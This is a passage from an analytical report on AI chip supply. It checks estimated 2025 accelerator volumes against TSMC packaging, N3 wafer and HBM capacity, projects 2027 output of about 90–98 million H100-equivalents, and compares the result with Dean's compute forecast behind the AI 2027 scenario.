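Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reports that about 100,000 of them were GH200 superchips, which include a conventional processor. Epoch AI assigns 45% of this stock to the third quarter of 2025 and spreads the rest over the other three quarters. It values the H200s at $3,480 each and subtracts the total, about $2.45 billion, from Nvidia's finished-goods inventory. Without that subtraction, the model would also count the same dollars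 as roughly 250,000 to 330,000 Blackwell chips.

Nvidia used the components for these H200s in 2025, but the chips enter the vendor sum only when Nvidia sells them. A capacity test for 2026 should therefore exclude any H200s sold from this stock. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg, so filling those orders would have required at least 1.3 million new chips. But Nvidia went on to sell few Hoppers to China, so a forecaster shouldn't reserve components for the full order.

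The model could easily count AMD's MI308X chips twice. AMD wrote off $800 million of them in the second quarter of 2025, after the new export rules, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, when it received licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI converts the whole $800 million into chips, dates their production to late 2024 and early 2025, and leaves out the fourth-quarter MI308X sales. Including those sales as well would count about 45% of the batch twice.

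### The results for 2024 and 2025

The four designers' estimated production in 2025 fits within the supply of advanced logic, packaging and memory, but leaves little packaging or memory to spare. It used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, 90% of the world's HBM by value and 10% of its advanced logic.

Epoch AI's figure for logic was about 11% in May 2026 and about 12% in the version with a 16-week lag, which also gave more than 90% for both CoWoS and HBM. That version compared chips sold in 2025 with the capacity available when their components were in production, starting in late 2024. TSMC had less CoWoS capacity then, so the chips took up a larger share of it. The newer method compares each calendar quarter's supply with all the components used in that quarter.

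The limiting component changed during this period:

| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 87% |
| HBM, by value | about 64% | about 85% | 92% | 97% | 90% |

Packaging supply became less tight because TSMC nearly doubled its monthly packaging capacity in 2025. Memory supply became tighter, partly because Nvidia's sales shifted to Blackwell chips, which have more memory. Nvidia's HBM purchases rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole HBM market doubled. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

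Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, which is one reason the four designers' share was so low that quarter. Much of that demand disappeared in early 2025, leaving more memory for American chip designers.

The supply of logic wafers was much less of a limit because phones, laptops and other products use most of it. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than the four AI chip designers combined. TSMC's factories were busy, but AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories. That will be harder from 2026, as the main accelerators move to N3 (Chiam and colleagues).

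Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different prices, yields and volumes to see whether demand could have exceeded supply. For 2025 as a whole, demand exceeded supply in about 0% of the runs for CoWoS and 5% for HBM. The results for single quarters are less certain. In the first quarter of 2025, demand for CoWoS exceeded TSMC's supply in a substantial share of the runs. A small error in when TSMC added capacity could produce this result even if the chip estimates were right.

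The four designers' estimated 97% share of HBM in late 2025 depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Nvidia's GPU-related raw materials were HBM and that Nvidia bought 70% of that stockpile in the fourth quarter. These assumptions add about $1 billion, or 9% of the market, to the quarter's memory use. If HBM made up only 30% of the raw materials, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the four designers' share would fall to about 93%.

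Other analysts' estimates mostly agree with these results. For 2025, JP Morgan estimated that AMD would use 52,000 CoWoS wafers, close to Epoch AI's 55,000. Its figure for Broadcom was 96,000, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, but Broadcom also makes chips for Meta. For HBM, the two sets of estimates look like this:

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
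| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| All four | 90% | 95% |

TrendForce's figures leave only half as much memory for everyone else. Both sets of estimates use the same small market, so a forecaster who chose the higher figure for each vendor would get a total of 96%.

Estimates of logic wafer use differ much more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 535,000 wafers for Nvidia, while Epoch AI's share implies about 280,000. The forecast dates from February 2025 and may cover more products. But even if it was right, all AI processors would have used about 700,000 wafers, or 18% of Epoch AI's estimate of world supply, so packaging and memory would still have been the tighter limits.

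### Errors that the test can miss

Comparing the annual total with supply cannot detect underestimates, and it also misses some overestimates. The four designers used 90% of the HBM, so a forecaster could overestimate all their volumes by about 11% before the total exceeded supply. The margin is about 15% for CoWoS, while the estimates could be nearly ten times too high before they exceeded the supply of logic.

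Much larger errors in a single vendor's volume can also pass the component test. Epoch AI's first Trainium2 count, for example, was about 1.1 million chips too high but would have passed. If Trainium2 needs about as much packaging as an H100, the extra chips would have used about 40,000 CoWoS wafers. Counting them all in 2025 would have raised the four designers' CoWoS share only from 87% to 93%. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra chips' HBM would have raised the memory share from 90% to about 95%.

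This test also can't settle the difference between Epoch AI's Blackwell count and Nvidia's. Jensen Huang's disclosure implies about 460,000 more packages through October 2025 than Epoch's revenue model does. By the formulas above, those extra packages would have needed about 6% each of the year's CoWoS and HBM. Supply was sufficient for either count, so Nvidia's disclosure remains the better evidence.

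The test counts packages, dies and gigabytes, so it is a weak check on computing power. Two chips with the same dies and memory use the same amount of supply even if one has twice the rated speed. A forecast can therefore pass the test and still get the H100e total wrong by assuming the wrong mix of chip generations.

Epoch AI labels the unaccounted-for share of supply "Other" rather than spare capacity because it has several possible causes. These include purchases by companies such as Meta and Huawei, idle packaging lines, stocks held by suppliers, and errors in the model. In the last quarter of 2024, this category held about $2.65 billion of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China that December, worth perhaps $1.3 to $1.7 billion. Chinese buying in one month could account for half or more of the remainder, but the cause of the rest is unclear.

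The remainder roughly limits how much the chipmakers left out of the vendor sum could produce. In 2025 it was about $3.5 billion of HBM, enough for roughly 970,000 B200s. Other HBM buyers had to share this amount, although Huawei could also use memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled in 2024. The limit doesn't apply to chips without HBM, such as Groq's.

Adding all CoWoS capacity together can also hide a shortage. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, a more complex version than Hopper and most custom chips need. In mid-2025, CoWoS-L supply remained tight while inventory built up for the simpler CoWoS-S. The four designers used 83% of total CoWoS capacity in the second quarter, but Nvidia couldn't necessarily have used the remaining 17% for Blackwell.

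If other companies packaged some of the four designers' chips, the model has the opposite problem and overstates how much of TSMC's capacity those chips used. DIGITIMES forecast in June 2025 that world capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging would grow by 48% to 1.313 million wafers in 2026, which implies about 890,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's supply estimate is lower, at about 640,000, because it covers only TSMC. Any overstatement will matter more as outsourcing grows. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a forecast that TSMC would make only 510,000 of the 595,000 CoWoS wafers Nvidia needed for 2026.

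Some of the agreement between sources may come from shared information. Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity figures partly from Nenni's post *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The same post estimates that Broadcom and AMD would account for 13% and 8% of CoWoS demand in 2025, and Epoch AI cites these shares to support its own results of 13% for Google and 8.6% for AMD. The 2025 capacity and customer shares were both forecasts, so their agreement with the model is weaker evidence than actual production counts would be.

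The volume estimates can also depend on packaging data. Morgan Stanley forecast Trainium production from CoWoS allocations, and Epoch AI treats that forecast as support for its Trainium2 count. If the bank overestimated Amazon's allocation, the Trainium2 count could be too high, and comparing it with the bank's CoWoS figures wouldn't reveal the mistake.

HBM sales are a more independent check because they come from memory makers' accounts, while most vendor estimates come from chip sales. But the assumed memory price can affect both sides of the comparison, because Epoch AI also uses it to estimate what a TPU costs and therefore how many Google can buy for a given amount of money. Raising that price by a third would add only about 12% to the estimated total cost of memory in Ironwood TPUs, because the estimated number of TPUs would fall.

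Nvidia's GPU count is estimated from revenue and selling prices, so assuming a higher memory price raises the company's estimated HBM spending almost proportionally. If all four designers had paid $17 per gigabyte instead of $15, their combined share of the 2025 HBM market would have risen from 90% to roughly 100%, with no change in the number of Nvidia GPUs. If the vendor sum needs slightly more HBM than exists, a forecaster should check the assumed memory price before cutting any vendor's volume.

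## Building a 2027 projection under a shared capacity limit

For 2025, a forecaster can compare estimated sales with components that suppliers have already made, but for 2027 both figures are forecasts. The projection below starts with the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon appear to want delivered in calendar 2027 and calculates the N3 wafers, packaging and memory they would require. If they require more of any of these than suppliers can make, the projection reduces the number of chips. It then converts the remaining chips to H100e. Several inputs have no public source and are marked as assumptions.

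### Packaging capacity

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose quickly during 2026. In April, Morgan Stanley expected 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month by 2027 (Wallstreetcn, *Morgan Stanley*, 2026). By July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported market talk of at least 200,000.

The table combines Morgan Stanley's September forecast, from 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026), with figures for outside packaging firms from 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor package chips that other companies make. EMIB-T, Intel's alternative to CoWoS, joins dies with small silicon bridges inside the package's base.

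| Wafers a month | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC CoWoS | 130,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| ASE and SPIL | 30,000 | 50,000 | 50,000–60,000 |
| Amkor | 20,000 | 30,000 | 55,000–60,000 |
| Intel EMIB-T (average for the year) | 5,000 | 15,000–20,000 | 40,000–45,000 |

TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2027, and chips sold that year enter packaging between November 2026 and October 2027. If capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures, TSMC can package about 1.84 million wafers in that period. The outside firms can add 720,000, for a total of 2.56 million.

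Morgan Stanley and UBS both forecast "250,000 wafers a month" for 2027, but they measure different things. Morgan Stanley's figure is an average over the year and includes Intel. UBS's, also in 华尔街见闻, is for CoWoS-type capacity at the end of the year. UBS expects 160,000 a month at the end of 2026, so its forecast implies an average of only about 205,000 for 2027.

华尔街见闻 also cites an estimate that CoWoS capacity could fall short of demand by about 700,000 wafers in 2027. That is almost exactly the gap between Morgan Stanley's midyear forecast of world demand (2.68 million wafers) and TSMC's own capacity for the calendar year (1.98 million). If the estimate compares those two numbers, it leaves out the outside firms, whose 780,000 wafers would close the gap.

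Little can now raise packaging capacity in time for 2027 deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports an eight-month wait for equipment in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, so a machine ordered after about February 2027 would arrive too late. The reported 20% price increase would do little to reduce demand, because at about $12,000 a wafer and 11 TPUs per wafer, it would add roughly $220 to a chip that costs Google about $12,000.

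### Wafers and memory

At the end of 2025, TSMC was producing about 1.6 million N3 wafers a year. The projection assumes 25% more, or 2 million wafers, for chips delivered in 2027. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. At that share, AI would get 1.72 million wafers. That 86% includes host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators.

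UBS's estimates are much lower, at 35% in 2026 and 72% in 2027. The two firms may define AI chips differently, but at the same assumed output, their 2027 estimates differ by 280,000 wafers. Both expect AI to displace consumer electronics. UBS expects Apple's share of N3 to fall from 38% to 14% in one year while Nvidia's rises from 10% to 30%.

The memory projection starts from TrendForce's forecast of more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM shipments in 2026, reported in I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) projects growth of 50 to 60% in 2027. At 55% growth, shipments would reach 46.5 billion gigabits, or 5.8 billion gigabytes.

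The projection first deducts about 7% from the memory supply, because memory enters packaging two months before the chip is sold, when supply is lower at this growth rate. It then deducts 10% for other buyers, assuming they take the same share as in 2025. It deducts another 2% for packaging losses, because TSMC now reports yields above 98% (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). That leaves about 4.76 billion gigabytes of memory in finished chips for the four vendors.

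Morgan Stanley's 2027 figure is similar, at 44.9 billion, but 金融界 gives the unit as gigabytes. The unit must be gigabits, because 44.9 billion gigabytes would be enough for 156 million Rubins.

The 2026 base is less certain than the growth rate. Chiam and colleagues treat 27.7 billion gigabits as nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand, which implies total demand of about 35 billion gigabits. If suppliers can meet that demand and then increase output by 55%, memory will not limit the four vendors in this projection.

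### What the vendors want to build

Nvidia's packaging bookings are a better measure of how many GPUs it wants to build than its revenue guidance, which already reflects expected supply. *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that in June, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use about 910,000 wafers of CoWoS-L, the type of packaging its AI GPUs need. An older Morgan Stanley estimate, relayed by GMT8 Press, equates 510,000 wafers with 5.4 million Nvidia chips, or 10.6 per wafer. At that rate, 910,000 wafers would make 9.6 million packages.

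The conversion rate is consistent with the estimate of Nvidia's output based on revenue. At that rate, Nvidia's 2026 bookings of about 650,000 wafers would make 6.9 million packages, close to the 7 million estimated from revenue for fiscal 2027. The die-size geometry used for the B200 gives almost 16 packages per wafer at a 98% yield, which would imply more than 14 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027, far more than the company's revenue guidance can support. The projection again uses a mix of 70% Rubin and 30% Blackwell Ultra packages, and counts any early Rubin Ultra as Rubin.

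AMD's projected CoWoS use overstates its AI chip supply because much of it is for Venice, the company's next server processor, which is not an accelerator. At midyear, Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD would use 530,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, four times as many as in 2026, with about 270,000 of them for Venice. By September the bank had cut the total to 345,000, including 210,000 for Venice, which leaves about 135,000 for AI GPUs.

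Morgan Stanley expects those wafers to produce 1.0 to 1.3 million MI450 and MI455 GPUs, or about 8.5 per wafer. At the MI455X's rating, the midpoint of 1.15 million equals 11.7 million H100e. Applying the same rate to all 345,000 wafers would give 2.9 million GPUs and 30 million H100e, which is about 18 million H100e too many. With the older total of 530,000 wafers, the error grows to 34 million H100e, about a third of the whole projection.

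Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, attributes AMD's larger share to demand for processors that run AI agents, so it doesn't mean that AMD's GPUs are displacing Nvidia's. Nvidia's 1.22 million wafers aren't all for GPUs either, since more than 300,000 are for Vera processors and network switches.

Google's total has two parts. Morgan Stanley forecasts $115 billion for Broadcom in fiscal 2027, presumably in AI revenue. The projection assumes that 70% of this comes from custom chips, that TPUs make up 75% of those, and that the average TPU price is $15,000, which gives about 4 million TPUs. It also assumes that half are Ironwood and half are the 8i. At 11 chips per wafer, they would need about 364,000 packaging wafers, which fits within Broadcom's total of 484,000.

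Estimates of MediaTek's TPU 8t volume conflict. MediaTek's revenue target implied 1 to 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each, while 华尔街见闻 reports 180,000 packaging wafers for 3.6 million chips. Both can be right only if MediaTek earns $3,300 to $4,400 per chip. The memory alone would cost about $3,200 per chip, so Google would probably have to buy it separately. The projection uses 2.4 million, roughly halfway between the two counts. Google's combined total of 6.4 million exceeds the 5 million that Morgan Stanley expected in late 2025, according to AI Gossip (2025).

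Amazon's packaging bookings grow from 88,000 wafers in 2026 to 126,000 in 2027. Scaling the 2026 estimate of 1.2 million Trainium chips by the same proportion gives 1.7 million chips for 2027, all assumed to be Trainium3. This total may be conservative. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip subsidiary has recently gained more N3 capacity.

| Chip | Packages (million) | N3 wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM (million GB) |
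|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 6.72 | 1,050,000 | 634,000 | 1,935 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2.88 | 0 | 272,000 | 829 |
| AMD MI450 and MI455 | 1.15 | 84,000 | 135,000 | 497 |
| Google Ironwood and 8i | 4.00 | 292,000 | 364,000 | 960 |
| Google 8t | 2.40 | 87,000 | 120,000 | 518 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.70 | 124,000 | 121,000 | 245 |
| Total | 18.85 | 1.64 million | 1.65 million | 4,985 |

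The N3 column is the weakest because it relies on an example from Chiam and colleagues, in which about 109,000 wafers make 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million Ironwoods. That is 6.4 Rubins per wafer, though a wafer would produce about 19 pairs of working compute dies at a 60% yield. The example probably also includes wafers for the processors and networking chips that go with each Rubin. The projection assumes that AMD's and Amazon's chips need as much N3 as an Ironwood, and that the single-die 8t needs half as much.

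### Comparing the plans with capacity

The packaging comparison also has to include the processors, switches and other companies' chips that use CoWoS. Morgan Stanley's September figures put their demand at about 790,000 wafers, which brings the total to 2.44 million.

| Component | Needed | Available | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.64 million | 1.72 million | 95% |
| CoWoS wafers, all chips | 2.44 million | 2.56 million | 95% |
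| HBM for the four vendors | 4.98 billion GB | 4.76 billion GB | 105% |

Memory is the limit, but only just. The vendors' plans need about 220 million gigabytes more than they can get. If every vendor takes the same 4.5% cut, the projection becomes:

| Vendor | Packages planned (million) | Packages after the cut (million) | H100e after the cut (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.60 | 9.2 | 63.7 |
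| AMD | 1.15 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| Google, from Broadcom | 4.00 | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| Google, from MediaTek | 2.40 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Amazon | 1.70 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Total | 18.85 | 18.0 | 98.5 |

The total before the cut was 103 million H100e, excluding Huawei and the smaller programmes. Among the smaller programmes, Morgan Stanley expects Microsoft to book packaging for 100,000 to 150,000 Maia 200 chips, and one of Broadcom's AI-lab customers, presumably OpenAI, to use 15,000 to 30,000 wafers.

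Nvidia's figure of 9.2 million packages is the most doubtful. Its guidance for fiscal 2028, which covers nearly the same period, implied about 7.7 million packages if prices rise by 15%. Selling 9.2 million for the same revenue would mean an average price of about $60,000, slightly below the estimated current price, even though Nvidia has announced increases. The revenue method undercounted Blackwell by 15% in 2025, and a similar error could explain much of the gap. Rubin may also need more packaging than the chips used to calculate the 10.6-per-wafer rate. If Nvidia sells only 7.7 million packages, there is enough memory for every company and the total is 90 million H100e.

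An N3 shortage would reduce computing power without reducing the number of packages. If AI gets only the 72% of N3 that UBS expects, the plans are about 130,000 wafers short even after the memory cut. Nvidia could respond by replacing 0.8 million Rubins with Blackwell Ultras, which don't use N3. The two chips carry the same amount of memory, so the package count would stay at 18 million, but total computing power would fall by about 5 million H100e.

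Nvidia and other vendors can also stretch the memory supply by putting less in each AI chip. According to TrendForce, Nvidia is considering memory stacks with 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, and several cloud companies are considering similar reductions. Eight layers hold a third less than 12 layers of the same memory chips. The same change to an ordinary Rubin would save 96 gigabytes per package, so making it on 2.3 million packages would close the shortage. The H100e total would rise, but each package with less memory would be less useful for running large models.

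Weak sales of phones and laptops could free some memory too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory in 2026. But a gigabit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area, so the same capacity would make only 7 to 9 billion gigabits of HBM. They expect shipments to fall by 10 to 15%, and memory makers have probably already planned for that, so adding the freed memory to a supply forecast would probably count it twice.

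### Who gets the wafers

The total also depends on which vendor receives scarce capacity. The 109,000 wafers in SemiAnalysis's example are a quarter of the N3 wafers that smartphones were due to use in 2026. If phone makers gave them up, the possible results would be:

| Use of 109,000 N3 wafers | Packages | H100e | HBM needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Rubin | 0.7 million | 6.2 million | 202 million GB |
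| All Ironwood | 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 288 million GB |

Rubin gives 77% more computing power with 30% less memory. Its advantage in memory bandwidth is only about 20%, at its reduced rating of 19.2 TB/s. In either case, the wafers are useless without extra memory, and this projection has none to spare.

Public evidence doesn't show how suppliers would divide a shortage, which is a reason to try several rules. The simplest rule cuts every vendor's supply in proportion to its demand. Another follows reported packaging bookings, assuming that memory goes to vendors that have reserved packaging capacity. MediaTek has booked more packaging than its 2.4 million chips need, so under this rule it gets all the memory it needs and the other vendors share the cut.

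The last rule follows TSMC's apparent priorities. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" that favours AI over consumer electronics, and DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that accelerators get TSMC's CoWoS capacity ahead of server processors. The order among accelerators is more of a guess. Longport reports that Nvidia has told investors it has secured enough TSMC capacity for strong growth in 2027. The calculation assumes that Nvidia's chips and Broadcom's TPUs, the largest programmes, get capacity first and that the memory makers follow the same order.

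| Rule | Total with a 4.5% shortage | Total with a 20% shortage | AMD GPUs with a 20% shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to demand | 98.5 million H100e | 82.5 million H100e | 0.92 million |
| By packaging bookings | 98.4 million H100e | 81.8 million H100e | 0.89 million |
| Largest programmes first | 99.3 million H100e | 86.0 million H100e | 0.24 million |

The choice of rule barely affects the total in a mild shortage and changes it by about 5% in a severe one. It affects AMD much more, with an almost fourfold difference in the last column. A forecast of the world total can therefore use the proportional rule, while a forecast for AMD or Amazon needs a wide range.

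The total depends more on which of its own chips Nvidia cuts than on the rule. If Nvidia absorbed the whole 4.5% shortage by making fewer Blackwell Ultras, the total would be 101 million H100e, compared with 96 million if it made fewer Rubins.

A severe HBM shortage is possible. In *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, Maruccia relays a forecast that HBM supply will meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. That demand probably includes orders that the vendors don't have enough wafers or packaging to fill, so cutting the projection by 40% would be a mistake.

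Bookings can also go out of date quickly, as AMD's did between midyear and September. Not all booked capacity goes to accelerators, either. Morgan Stanley expects about 80,000 of TSMC's CoWoS-L wafers to go to AMD's Venice server CPUs because the outside firms are expanding more slowly than planned. AMD could use those wafers to package 680,000 more GPUs (6.9 million H100e) if it also had another 290 million gigabytes of memory.

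### How outside factories loosen the limit

ASE, SPIL and Amkor add only packaging capacity. TSMC still has to make the compute dies, and the memory comes from the same three suppliers. In 2027, the packaging companies mainly take server processors off TSMC's lines. Without their 720,000 wafers, total CoWoS demand would exceed capacity by a third. But another 200,000 wafers from them would leave the projection at 98.5 million H100e, because memory would still be the limit.

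Intel's packaging works in much the same way for chips whose dies come from TSMC. Samsung can loosen the limit further because it makes logic wafers as well as memory. For example, the Groq chip it makes for Nvidia is additional to everything in this projection. Wallstreetcn reported in April that Nvidia will add Samsung as a second supplier in 2027, but it is unclear how many more chips this will provide.

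The easiest way to double-count this capacity is to add the outside firms to a forecast that already includes them. Morgan Stanley's average of 250,000 wafers a month already includes roughly 165,000 from TSMC, 65,000 from ASE, SPIL and Amkor, and 17,500 from Intel. Adding the outside firms' 65,000 again would overstate capacity by 780,000 wafers a year.

Two companies can also work on the same package. CoWoS has two main stages, attaching the dies to a wafer and then mounting the result on a base called a substrate. Morgan Stanley expects TSMC to need more partners for the second stage. If Amkor mounts a package that TSMC has begun, both companies may report capacity for the same accelerator.

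A forecaster who converted both CoWoS and EMIB capacity into chips could also count some of Amazon's Trainium3s twice. Trainium chips appear in the CoWoS bookings, and 金融界 names Trainium3 as a main user of EMIB-M, an older version of Intel's technology. The estimate of 1.7 million units avoids this problem because it covers all Trainium chips, regardless of who packages them.

Intel's capacity is also easy to miscount, because one EMIB-T substrate yields 16 very large packages, about four times as many as a CoWoS wafer. Morgan Stanley has already converted Intel's 2028 capacity of 40,000 to 45,000 a month into CoWoS wafers, so the right multiplier is four or five packages per wafer, which gives at least 2 million packages a year. Multiplying by 16 would wrongly give about 8 million.

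### Fubon's forecast for 2028

Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* describes a forecast by the Taiwanese firm Fubon Research in which Intel's role is much more important. Fubon believes Google plans to have 12 to 15 million TPUs made in 2028, compared with 12.4 million Nvidia GPUs. It expects the TPU v9 to have four compute dies and doubts that TSMC alone can supply enough.

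The packaging figures support that doubt. Morgan Stanley estimates that one CoWoS wafer, or its Intel equivalent, yields only four or five packages of a v9 design called Humufish. If all 12 to 15 million of Google's 2028 TPUs were that large, they would need 2.7 to 3.3 million wafers. TSMC's capacity for the year is about 2.8 million. Nvidia's 12.4 million GPUs would need another 1.2 million wafers at the 2026 rate, and more if Rubin Ultra is larger.

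Together, the two companies would use 3.8 to 4.5 million wafers. Morgan Stanley forecasts 4.5 million for all packaging of this type in 2028, including Intel's. At the upper end, nothing would be left for AMD, Amazon, server processors or network switches.

Intel can't close a gap of that size. Morgan Stanley expects it to package nearly 3 million Humufish chips by the end of 2028, at most a quarter of the 12 to 15 million in Google's reported plan. The plan already includes these chips, so adding them to it would count them twice. Google also can't easily move a chip from one supplier to the other late in the process, because designers have to plan compute dies for a specific packaging technology.

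The die count makes the plan look even less likely. The 2027 projection has Google using 10.4 million compute dies. Fubon's forecast would require 48 to 60 million in 2028, roughly five times as many, while Morgan Stanley expects packaging capacity to grow by half. If Google kept its 2027 share of packaging, about 20%, it could make around 4 million TPUs of this size, or 6 million with a 30% share. Smaller designs would raise both numbers, but Fubon's figure is still better evidence of Google's demand than of its future supply.

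### How the errors combine

When vendors compete for a fixed supply, errors in the forecasts for each vendor partly cancel. If Nvidia gets less memory than expected, another vendor gets more. But an error in the estimate of total supply shifts every vendor's forecast in the same direction.

After the cut, Nvidia uses about 2.6 billion gigabytes of memory and Google 1.4 billion. Nvidia's mix provides about 24 H100e per 1,000 gigabytes and Google's about 15, for a combined total of about 85 million H100e. The next table compares an error in how the two companies share the memory with an error in the amount available. The last column combines the vendor errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes the errors are unrelated.

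| Error | Nvidia (million H100e) | Google (million H100e) | Actual change in total | If treated as unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion GB moves from Nvidia to Google | −4.8 | +3.0 | −1.8 | ±5.7 |
| Memory supply is 10% lower | −6.4 | −2.1 | −8.5 | ±6.7 |

Treating the errors as unrelated overstates the first by a factor of three and understates the second by about a fifth. In practice both kinds occur together, so the usual method may give a reasonable range by accident, but it isn't reliable because the balance between them changes with each year's shortage.

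A Monte Carlo simulation should draw the supply of wafers, packaging and memory once per run and use the same values for every vendor. It should then draw the vendors' plans, cut them if they exceed the supply, and draw the generation mix last. If the simulation drew each vendor's final volume separately, many runs would contain more chips than the suppliers could support.

The limit also makes the range lopsided. The projection falls from 98.5 million to about 89 million H100e with 10% less memory, but rises only to 103 million with 10% more, because the vendors then have all the memory they planned to use. Those two results average 96 million, so a simulation will tend to give a lower average than a single calculation with central inputs.

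Rubin's share of Nvidia's output has a similar effect. If it were 50% instead of 70%, the total would fall by almost 12 million H100e. The share can't rise nearly as far, because the N3 wafers left over in the original plan would make only about 0.5 million more Rubins. If those replaced Blackwell Ultras, they would add 3 million H100e.

A pessimistic case, with 7.7 million Nvidia packages, a 50% Rubin share and the lower rating for the TPU 8i, gives 75 million H100e. An optimistic case, with enough memory for every plan and the extra Rubins, gives 106 million. The best estimate for the four vendors in 2027 is 90 to 98 million H100e. The choice within that range depends mainly on whether Nvidia's packaging bookings or its revenue guidance is the better guide.

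## Comparing the total with published forecasts and with power capacity

The total can be wrong even when every input looks reasonable. A forecaster can check it against forecasts that don't use vendor roadmaps, and can convert it into gigawatts to see whether there are enough data centres to run the chips.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

The computing power in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario comes from a forecast published in April 2025. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, didn't project each vendor's sales but multiplied two worldwide quantities:

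H100e made in a year = chip area produced × performance per unit of area

For 2025, Dean expected a total chip area equal to that of 9 million H100s, with an average performance 1.22 times that of an H100, or 11 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Dean expected performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35 times a year, in line with a trend Epoch AI measured. Nvidia's plans seemed to fit this trend, as Dean predicted that Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic with 2.4 times as much silicon, a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area over three years. To estimate growth in total chip area, Dean assumed that packaging and memory capacity would each double every year, then divided that doubling by about 1.2 because newer chips would be harder to make. This gave growth of 1.65 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in total performance of about 2.25 times a year.

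| | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Later estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2024 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Made in 2025 | 11 | 13.7 |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Made in 2026 | 25 | about 30 |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 | about 50 |
| Made in 2027 | 60 | 90–98 |
| Stock at end of 2027 | 100 | about 140–150 |

The later estimates for 2024 and 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, using the corrected Trainium2 counts and Voronoi's total for the last quarter of 2025. The 2027 figure is also a forecast, taken from the capacity-limited projection for four vendors.

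The vendor estimates for July to September 2026 add up to about 8.6 million H100e, assuming AMD and Huawei sold as much as in late 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly sales grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which implies 8.9 million for the same quarter. Both figures support a total stock of just over 40 million at the end of September, so the stock reached Dean's year-end figure about three months early. If fourth-quarter sales only match those of the third, the stock will be about 50 million at the end of the year.

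### What the agreement proves

Dean's forecast of the chip stock at the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low, but partly because several errors cancelled out. Dean assumed 2 million H100e existed before 2023, equivalent to more than 6 million of Nvidia's older A100s. Epoch AI counts only about 700,000 A100s sold in 2022. This high starting stock offset much of the shortfall in Dean's forecast of 2025 production, which was 20% too low. Dean also assumed chips last roughly four years, while Epoch AI never removes old chips from its total.

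The vendor figures for 2024 also contain errors that cancel out. Dean estimated that Google added 1 million H100e that year and that Nvidia shipped about 3 million, while Epoch AI's data give 730,000 and 3.3 million. Both pairs add up to about 4 million, so two forecasts can agree on the total while disagreeing about each vendor's share.

The two sources also cover slightly different chips. Dean counts only those with at least about a quarter of an H100's processing performance, which excludes Google's TPU v5e and Nvidia's H20. According to Epoch AI, vendors sold about 2.4 million of these two excluded chips in 2024, but they amounted to only about 430,000 H100e. The difference in coverage therefore matters little here, though it would greatly affect a comparison of chip counts.

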